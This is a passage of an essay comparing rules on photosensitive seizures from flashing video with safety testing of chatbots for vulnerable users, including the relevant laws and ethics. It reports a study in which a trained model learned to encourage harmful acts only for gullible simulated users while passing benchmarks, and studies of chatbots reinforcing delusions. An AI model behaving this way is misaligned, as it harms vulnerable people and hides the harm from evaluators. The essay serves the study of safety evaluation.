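| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

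The first group, at 0.07% of users, is about one in 1,400, nearly three times the usual estimate for photosensitive epilepsy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs in one week, and the number over a year could be much higher. OpenAI also could not count people who were unwell but wrote nothing that revealed it. Sampling messages instead of users makes the group look even smaller, because only about one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania.

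OpenAI's software flags conversations that match written descriptions of each kind of distress. The company warns that small differences in method can change the results considerably when the signs are so rare, and that finding most of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. For example, suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share. OpenAI's post does not give its detector's error rates, so its figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

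OpenAI tested its model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of distress, rather than on random traffic. It chose conversations that earlier models tended to handle badly, which is the enriched sampling described in the previous section. On the conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, automated scoring found that an updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. This is an 89% drop in failures on the test, and OpenAI estimates a 65% drop in real use.

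Multiplying the remaining 8% by 560,000 users would not give a valid estimate of how many received a bad response. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. The tests can show that one version handles hard cases better than another, but not how many people either version harms.

### When the response depends on the user

A hazardous clip shows every viewer the same flashes, so a tester who is not photosensitive can still measure them. But a chatbot writes a new response for each user, and a harmful one may appear only in conversations with vulnerable people.

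An early experiment showed how training could produce this pattern. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. The researchers made some of these users gullible, meaning that those users gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

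Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not detect the change. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original. The benchmark prompts lacked the cues that set off the behaviour. The rarity of gullible users does not explain the result on its own, since a random sample of 100 training conversations would have had an 87% chance of including one. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the behaviour.

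The experiment used only simulated users, which were designed to reward harmful advice, so it does not show that any commercial chatbot has learned to do this. Later studies have tested commercial chatbots directly.

The same response can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then had a language model rate each answer's safety twice, once for a generic user and once for a specific person whose profile a professional had written. For highly vulnerable people, the score fell from about 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

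The researchers then included as many as five facts about the person in the question to see whether the chatbots' advice became safer. This did not fully close the gap, even when professionals had chosen the most relevant facts. The exact scores depend on the judge, which the team did not validate against a large set of human ratings.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scale to real conversations. In Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 1,252 people shared all their ChatGPT conversations, of which 15,555 were about health. The study scored each conversation by its worst response, much as the broadcasting rules rate a clip by its worst second. When the judge had no information about the user, it rated about one conversation in five as high-risk. When it was also given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, that share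 rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice went from one of the safest-looking topics to one of the riskiest, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can hurt someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder.

About a quarter of the conversations first rated safe were rated unsafe once the judge had information about the user. They made up roughly 19 or 20 percent of all conversations, which is more than the net rise in unsafe ratings, so the added information must also have made some advice look safer. The participants were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, and the judge estimated risk without data on whether anyone came to harm. Still, these were real questions from real people, and testing each conversation on its own would have missed much of the risk.

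If the chatbot itself receives the user's background, its answers usually score better. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. Each scenario comes with and without details about the user, such as age, emotional state and history of self-harm. Adding these details raised the average safety score across six models from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Part of this gain is built into the scoring, because one of the three criteria is how well the answer fits the user's circumstances, and a model that doesn't know them can hardly do well on it. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found a similar improvement in eight models that interpret images as well as text.

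In practice, a chatbot often lacks this information. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), which presents another benchmark of this kind, acknowledges that its method assumes the model already knows the user's profile. Wu and colleagues built a system that asks for the most useful details. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%. Background information can also make a chatbot less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how a model that remembers harmless facts about a user can mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one.

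### Tests with simulated and real vulnerable users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent to a stratified evaluation. A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as seeking agreement with a false belief or permission for a risky act. This made 30 simulated users, who each had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, or 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A second model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

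Among simulated users with mental illness, those with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning responses and those with OCD the least. Simulated users with the same six aims but no mental illness drew significantly less concerning responses, so testing only healthy users would have made the chatbots look safer than they were for users with mental illness. The user's aim also mattered. Responses to users with OCD were usually low-risk, but much less so when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky.

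The chatbots also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and judged the responses, the team retested Claude with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's average rose to 1.9, still the lowest. All of these models are now at least a year old, and in most model families, newer versions did better than older ones.

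Three conversations per combination are enough to compare broad groups, but not to rule out occasional failures. If a chatbot failed badly in 10% of conversations with one kind of user, three conversations would include no bad failure 73% of the time.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversations provided by 18 people who had experienced delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers selected 589 excerpts that contained harmful behaviour, gave newer models the conversation up to each user message, and scored the next response for 16 behaviours. These included endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings and failing to discourage self-harm.

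In the original transcripts, 86.2% of responses in the relevant excerpts showed delusion-related behaviours, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original responses, the rate was only 50.3%. They had picked excerpts in which it behaved badly, so a second attempt would tend to look better even if nothing had changed. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore the fairer comparison, and it is still a large improvement. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant responses, compared with 5.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

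### What a missing limit takes away

A clip can fail the broadcasting rules because of one second of video, but nobody knows how much of a conversation a safety test has to cover. When Moore and colleagues added another 350 earlier messages before the excerpts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Weilnhammer and colleagues also saw concerning behaviour increase as conversations went on, but they stopped after ten exchanges, so their test could not have detected an effect that takes hundreds of messages to build up. OpenAI reports that its models stayed over 95% reliable on its own set of difficult long conversations. The tests use different conversations and scoring, and there is no standard for which of them a chatbot has to pass.

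Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the harm often built up through responses that would be supportive in another context. Reassurance may help an anxious user but strengthen the false belief of a user with psychosis. Replacing one concerning response with a calmer one made responses safer for at least the next five exchanges. A reviewer who saw only the later responses could not have found the turning point.

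Without a limit, people have to decide whether a response is harmful, and experts often disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health using the same instructions. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Some raters were consistently stricter than others, so adding more raters would not remove the disagreement.

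Other studies found better agreement. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the responses were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is only moderate. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on criteria for responses to psychosis. Clinicians had helped write those criteria, but the raters were not specialists. Detailed instructions may make ratings more consistent, though consistent ratings can still be wrong. The abacavir researchers could check doctors' diagnoses against a patch test, but there is no equivalent test for a chatbot's response.

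Automated judges have the same problem, because developers validate them against human ratings. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings of responses to simulated users at risk of suicide with those of clinicians. In 61 of 1,350 comparisons, or 4.5%, the clinician rated the potential for harm as high and GPT-4o did not. That figure is also an average over mostly less serious cases, so GPT-4o must have missed a larger share of the responses that clinicians considered dangerous.

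Simulated users make these tests possible without putting anyone at risk, but they may not behave like real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. On an index of similarity to human behaviour, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap in coding and writing tasks too.

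In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Simulated patients did better than real participants, and their results only weakly predicted which cases people would find difficult. The models tested are now old, but even if newer ones have better medical knowledge, that alone would not make users describe their symptoms fully.

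Clinicians rated 44% of the simulated mental-health exchanges as genuine-sounding and another 36% as broadly plausible. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that a set of conversations can be plausible one by one and still leave out much of how real people behave. They describe their results as a minimum level of risk, but that is hard to accept as an estimate of how often chatbots fail, because they instructed the simulated users to provoke failures. Overly cooperative simulated users could instead make a test understate failures, and without data from real vulnerable users, nobody can say which error is larger.

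Real transcripts avoid this problem but have others. Eighteen people can't represent everyone at risk, and each test response in *DelusionEval* follows a conversation that another model had already shaped. The user never reacts to the new response, so the test can't show whether a safer answer would have changed what happened next.

### How far the comparison holds

The table applies the five conditions to each case.

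| Condition | Flashing video | The two drug reactions | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known susceptible group | yes, but mostly not as individuals | yes, and a gene test finds most individuals | partly, from what users write |
| Physical trigger | yes | yes | no |
| Published limit | yes | no limit on dose, but a clear rule that carriers avoid the drug | no |
| Test without exposing a person | yes | yes, the gene test comes before the first dose | yes, but simulations and old transcripts may mislead |
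| Fix that costs others little | yes | yes, though many carriers give up a drug they could have taken | uncertain |

The first condition supports the comparison because averages hide psychological harm just as they hide seizures, and tests that focus on vulnerable users reveal differences that general tests miss. Even with imperfect labels, a developer can choose the groups, oversample them and report each group's results separately. When two models differ as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did, disagreement between raters is unlikely to reverse their ranking.

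Ranking models does not show whether even the best one is safe enough. A video developer can limit every clip to three flashes a second, but a chatbot developer has no comparable number and could meet a target by redefining a bad response or choosing easier conversations. Remedies for chatbots are also less certain because, unlike slowing a flash, they may involve a trade-off. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that making a chatbot more empathetic, to stop it from enabling harmful acts, could make users more dependent on it.

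On balance, the sampling methods carry over to chatbots, but the pass mark does not. A fixed limit can work for clear failures, such as giving a suicidal user information about suicide methods, which *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* found in two of its ratings. But a chatbot could pass a test for overt failures and still reinforce delusions. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4-mini never facilitated self-harm or violence, yet 11.2% of its responses in the relevant excerpts showed delusion-related behaviours.

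## Who should carry the burden of protection?

Developers, platforms, device makers and viewers can each help prevent a generated clip from causing a seizure. The developer can check the clip before the user receives it, and a platform can check it when someone uploads it. The viewer's phone or television can dim the flashes during playback. The viewer can also heed a warning and look away, but that works only for people who know they are photosensitive. Britain's detailed rules on flashing images apply mainly to broadcasters, advertisers and people who send such images maliciously, and hardly at all to the company whose model made the clip.

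### Four places to act

| Who acts | Are undiagnosed viewers protected? | What other viewers lose | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, by checking every clip | yes | some intended effects, and some harmless clips altered by mistake | video from other generators, cameras and editing software |
| Platform, by checking uploads | yes | the same, across all uploaded video | video on other sites |
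| Device, by filtering playback | only if the filter is on by default | a dimmer or blurrier picture | the first few flashes, and apps the filter doesn't cover |
| Viewer, by heeding a warning | mostly not | a few seconds, and perhaps a spoiler | anything the viewer decides to watch |

Checking generated video for flashing is most efficient when the developer does it. If a million people watch a clip, the developer checks it only once, while filters on viewers' devices would repeat the check a million times. But the developer's check misses clips from downloaded models and any flashing a user adds later in an editor.

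A platform could catch those clips too, along with ordinary camera footage. But it handles far more harmless video, so it would raise far more false alarms and place a greater burden on other users.

A filter on the device can cover video from any source. ITU suggests filters in television sets for the few viewers whom limits on programmes can't protect. Such a filter would typically cut flicker at ten cycles a second or faster by at least 20 decibels, to a tenth of its strength or less. A brightness change of 80 cd/m2 would shrink to 8, well below the threshold for a flash. The filter also blurs the picture somewhat, and stronger protection blurs it more. Slower flashing could still get through, including the failing clip from the earlier worked example, which flashes five times a second. For extremely photosensitive people, ITU also describes a filter to place in front of the screen, with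 one layer that reflects deep red light and another that darkens all colours evenly.

Warnings burden other viewers least but protect the fewest people. Most of the children who had seizures during the *Pokémon* broadcast had never had one before, so a warning would probably not have helped them. Microsoft gives much the same reason for telling game developers to remove hazardous flashing rather than rely on a warning screen. It also tells them to test every game, whether or not the flashing is intentional.

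### What settings and warnings offer now

Most of the relevant settings on social media control whether videos play automatically. The Channel's *Being Safe on Social Media* explains how to turn off autoplay in several apps. One app's setting applies only to mobile data, so videos could still start automatically over Wi-Fi. According to the guide, YouTube's setting only stops another video from starting after the first one ends. *Tips for using social media with photosensitivity*, from the blog Veronica With Four Eyes, suggests muting words that often accompany flashing content, but this doesn't filter out flashing videos whose captions lack those words.

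In 2020 TikTok announced warnings on videos with potentially harmful effects, with an option to "Skip All", according to Uxcel's design lesson *Avoid rapidly flashing videos and animations*. This option is more useful than an autoplay switch because the user doesn't have to judge each video, but it depends on TikTok identifying the right ones. iPhone users have to turn on Apple's Dim Flashing Lights setting themselves.

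Even people who know they are photosensitive find these tools hard to use. *Not Only Annoying but Dangerous* (Williams, Park and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 38 photosensitive social media users, including people who get migraines, nausea or dizziness from flashing as well as people who have seizures. All but two came across flashing content at least "sometimes", and eight had been deliberately sent dangerous GIFs (short looping animations). Half had tried to report dangerous content but found no suitable category on any platform. Only 22 knew about autoplay settings, and seven said their settings had reset to the default after an update.

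A survey of 38 people can't show how common these experiences are among all photosensitive users, especially if those with bad experiences were more likely to respond. But the missing report category doesn't depend on who responded, and it means the platforms' complaint figures would have understated the problem. Williams and colleagues also ran five workshops in which 18 design students sketched possible protections. The most common ideas were graded warnings (18 mentions), ways to report flashing (17) and filters over the picture (16), followed by extra steps before someone could send a flashing post (12) or play one (10). A filter or a step before sending could protect people who don't know they are photosensitive. The participants also pointed out a conflict of interest, because platforms earn money from advertisements that play automatically.

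The best evidence on warnings is in *Design considerations for photosensitivity warnings in visual media* (2024), for which South, Yildirim and colleagues analysed 595 user-written warnings on DoesTheDogDie, a website where people describe upsetting or dangerous content in films and television. They also interviewed five people with diagnosed photosensitive epilepsy and showed them a prototype that listed the number, times and lengths of flashing sequences in a video.

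All five found a single general disclaimer at the beginning insufficient and preferred to know when each sequence starts, how long it lasts, how severe it is and whether it fills the screen. They would rather skip a few seconds than miss the whole video, and they wanted to decide for themselves. Some also valued descriptions written by people, although the website's warnings were inconsistent and sometimes gave away the plot.

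A flash detector already finds the start and end of each sequence, so a developer or platform could provide most of this information with little extra work. Choosing how much flashing to allow would be harder. The interviewees said their sensitivity changed with sleep, stress and medication, so a limit that suited someone one day might be too loose the next. All five had a diagnosis, so they also can't represent undiagnosed people, who would have no reason to skip anything.

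### Deliberate attacks and the offence of sending flashing images

In December 2016 a Twitter user sent a strobing image to Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had written about his epilepsy, with a message saying he deserved a seizure. The image triggered one that lasted eight minutes, according to ABA Journal's *Twitter user charged with aggravated assault for sending strobe image*. A Texas grand jury indicted the alleged sender for assault and described the tweet and the GIF as part of a "deadly weapon", Roberts (2017) reported in Fortune. *Animations causing harm* (2025) found no record of a criminal sentence. In a civil case, the sender agreed in 2020 to pay Eichenwald $100,000.

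Attackers targeted a much larger group in November 2019, during National Epilepsy Awareness Month in the United States, by sending flashing images to thousands of the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter followers. *Hackers Targeted Epilepsy Foundation With Strobe Lights Aiming to Induce Seizures* (Samsel, 2019) reports that the charity counted thirty attacks in the first week.

Targeting the Epilepsy Foundation's followers made the attack far more dangerous. Threatpost reported that the foundation had more than 33,000 followers. A random group of that size would include about eight people with photosensitive epilepsy. If half of the followers had epilepsy and 3% of those were photosensitive, there would have been about 500. A developer's estimate of the average risk to viewers is of little use for predicting the harm when someone deliberately sends a clip to the people it can hurt.

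A similar attack in Britain in 2020 led to a change in the law. An eight-year-old boy named Zach, who has epilepsy, was raising money for the Epilepsy Society when trolls flooded the charity's profile with flashing images. The trolls also singled out people celebrating a year without seizures, which allowed them to apply to drive again. Zach was unharmed, but others reported seizures. The Epilepsy Society found that the police could do nothing under existing law.

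Section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, known as "Zach's law", came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 31 January 2024. It makes it an offence to send flashing images electronically, without a reasonable excuse, intending to harm someone with epilepsy. The sender must either know or suspect that a particular person who might see the images has epilepsy, or be able to foresee that someone with epilepsy would be among the viewers. Showing someone the images on a device is a separate offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

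Harm includes alarm or distress as well as a seizure, and prosecutors have to prove only that the sender intended it. The Act contains no numerical limits. An image counts if it risks causing a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy, so one within the broadcasting limits could still qualify.

Ministers' answers do not show how often prosecutors have used the offence. In May 2024 the Attorney General had no prosecution data for the new Act and could confirm only a conviction for cyberflashing, which means sending unwanted sexual images (Prentis, 2024, *Online Safety Act 2023*). In March 2025 a justice minister's written answer told an MP which official database counts prosecutions for flashing images but did not give the number (Sackman, 2025, *Crime*). Seven months later another minister reported 294 convictions for threatening communications in 2024 and 14 for false ones, but also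 gave no figure for flashing images (Narayan, 2025, *Malicious Communications Act 1988*).

### How British rules apply to programmes and advertisements

British broadcasters have to prevent accidental harm as well. In 2015 Ofcom's Rule 2.12 required them to keep the risk to photosensitive viewers low. A broadcaster could depart from the technical limits only if following them was not reasonably practicable and it could justify the flashing editorially, and it then had to warn viewers.

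That year Ofcom found that the BBC had broken the rule in the live final of *The Voice UK*, a singing contest. Julian Wilkins (2015) reports in *BBC breaches Ofcom’s Code about reducing the risk to viewers* that during one song, the lights flashed for more than 1.5 seconds and later for more than 3.5 seconds. The longer sequence had about 20 flashes, nearly six a second, which is almost twice the limit.

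The production company had tested the lighting at the dress rehearsal, and the lighting had failed. The lighting director made changes, and the team assumed the changes had solved the problem. The BBC's procedures required the team to refer a failed test to the commissioning editor, but nobody did. Ofcom decided the BBC had enough time to fix the lighting, so it did not consider whether the flashing was editorially justified. The BBC then introduced new procedures. A developer that repairs a generated clip could make the same mistake by not running the detector again.

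Only one person had complained to Ofcom. By contrast, several people with epilepsy contacted the Epilepsy Society about strobe lighting in an advertisement for the mobile network O2. The advertisement had passed the required flash test. Ryan reports in *O2 confirms its advert has passed photosensitive epilepsy safety tests* that the charity reviewed it and thought it probably met the standards, because the flashing was not sustained and was no faster than five times a second. Ranking the two cases by number of complaints would have put them in the wrong order. But the complaints about O2 may still have reflected a real risk, since some people react to flashing within the limits.

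Advertisers have their own rules, which also cover online advertising. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) tells them to make sure their work has passed the Harding test or an equally robust one. In 2012 it upheld complaints about a Citroën television advertisement in which the word "YES" flashed on an orange background. Ofcom analysed the advertisement and found that parts of it broke three technical limits. On an undated page, the ASA says it has yet to uphold such a complaint about advertising outside broadcasting. This may mean that few online advertisements break the rules, or that few viewers know they can complain.

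### Which of these laws reach the developer?

A television channel that broadcasts a hazardous generated clip is responsible under Ofcom's rules, and a company that uses the clip in an advertisement has to meet the advertising rules. The channel or the company could demand that the developer supply clips within the limits, but neither set of rules requires the developer to do so when an ordinary user asks for a video.

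Section 183 is an even poorer fit, because a developer whose model accidentally produces flashing doesn't intend to harm anyone. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the provider of an internet service also doesn't count as the sender of what its users send. Someone who generates a clip and sends it to hurt a person with epilepsy can commit the offence, but the company that supplied the tool normally would not.

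Disability law may reach further. The charity Epilepsy Action says that people who produce flashing content in Britain may be breaking the law if they give no warning and someone has a seizure. It also notes that public bodies must follow the 2018 accessibility regulations. It is uncertain how a court would apply discrimination law to a video generator, partly because the user requests the clip and may be the one who publishes it.

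In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to use technology that meets WCAG 2.0, which includes the three-flash limit. A 2024 rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act applies WCAG 2.1 to state and local government websites but sets no technical standard for private companies' websites. A developer that sells to a federal agency therefore has a reason to meet the flash limit, but one that serves only consumers has no equally specific duty.

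The European Accessibility Act has applied to many private businesses since June 2025. It requires products such as consumer computers, smartphones and e-readers to avoid triggering photosensitive seizures. It also covers services such as online shops and banking. A developer that sells subscriptions to consumers may have to make its website accessible, but it is less clear that this duty extends to each clip its users generate.

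Two provisions of the EU's AI Act protect vulnerable people, but neither covers seizures caused by ordinary generated video. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This could apply to a chatbot that pressures a disabled user into a dangerous decision, but not to flashing, which causes a seizure without changing anyone's decisions. The Act also requires developers of "high-risk" systems to consider children and other vulnerable groups when managing risks, but the high-risk categories cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not ordinary video generation.

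These laws mostly regulate whoever broadcasts, advertises or maliciously sends a clip, even though the developer is often in the best position to check it. A simple remedy would be to require developers of public video generators to apply a published flash limit by default. Broadcasters have worked under such limits for decades, and software to check clips against them already exists.

### How much should other viewers give up?

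Whoever sets such a requirement has to decide how strict the limit should be. ITU wants measures to be "proportionate to the risks" and not to place undue burdens on broadcasters or producers. It expects its limits to protect the overwhelming majority of photosensitive people, and leaves the few most sensitive people to rely on filters at home.

The total-benefit argument for this position rests on the sum of everyone's gains and losses. At the assumed 10% risk to susceptible viewers, a hazardous clip causes one seizure per 40,000 viewings. Dimming one second of the clip would prevent that seizure but make that second slightly duller for 40,000 people, a total of about 11 hours of viewing. Almost anyone would accept that trade. But limits strict enough to protect people who react to a single flash would affect lightning, camera flashes and many ordinary cuts. Although the loss per viewer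 might still be small, it would recur in nearly every programme, and the stricter limits would prevent far fewer seizures.

Some philosophers reject this kind of addition. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker trapped in a television station who is getting painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon argues that they should do so at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what the worker suffers. The same reasoning suggests that preventing one person's seizure justifies removing the flashes from a concert scene, even if that makes the scene duller for a billion viewers.

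A critic could reply that the worker is certain to suffer, while a viewer faces only a risk. People often accept small risks of severe harm for modest benefits, as when they drive to a cinema. If nobody knew who was susceptible, each viewer might reasonably accept a one-in-40,000 chance of a seizure to see the film as its director intended. But a susceptible child faces a 10% chance of a seizure whether or not the parents know, and enjoys the flashing no more than anyone else. Undiagnosed viewers also don't know what risk they are accepting, whereas drivers have a rough idea.

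These two views differ much less when protection takes little away from other viewers. Both support removing flicker that nobody requested and dimming a strobe effect if viewers would hardly notice the change. The case for protection is stronger if we count the other people it would help. Microsoft says repetitive flashing can also cause problems for people with migraine, autistic people and people with sensory processing disorder. The ITU's decision to leave the most sensitive viewers to home filters also has some justification, because someone who reacts to a single flash will probably find out early from ordinary television, which is full of flashes, and can then use a filter.

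Flashing is harder to avoid in news, because a broadcaster can't control the camera flashes at a live press conference, and altering footage of a real event may remove something viewers need to see. British practice is to warn viewers beforehand. This exception has little relevance to generated video, since there is usually no event to record and the developer controls every frame.

Artistic value matters more, since a director may want flashing for the discomfort it causes. We Got This Covered's article *Is ‘Spider-Man: Across the Spider-Verse’ Safe for Photosensitive Viewers To See?* predicted that a toned-down version of the film would provoke a backlash over the directors' artistic vision, and doubted that making one would be practical once production had finished. With generated video, software can make a dimmer copy in seconds, so the artist can keep the original.

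A sensible arrangement would make the dimmer copy the default and let adults choose the original after a warning that lists when the flashing occurs. Artists would lose some viewers' first reaction to the original, and people with a diagnosis could decide for themselves. An undiagnosed adult who chose the original could still have a seizure. Someone who believes enjoyment can never outweigh a seizure would have to forbid the original, while someone who weighs total benefits against total harms could allow it if enough people valued it.
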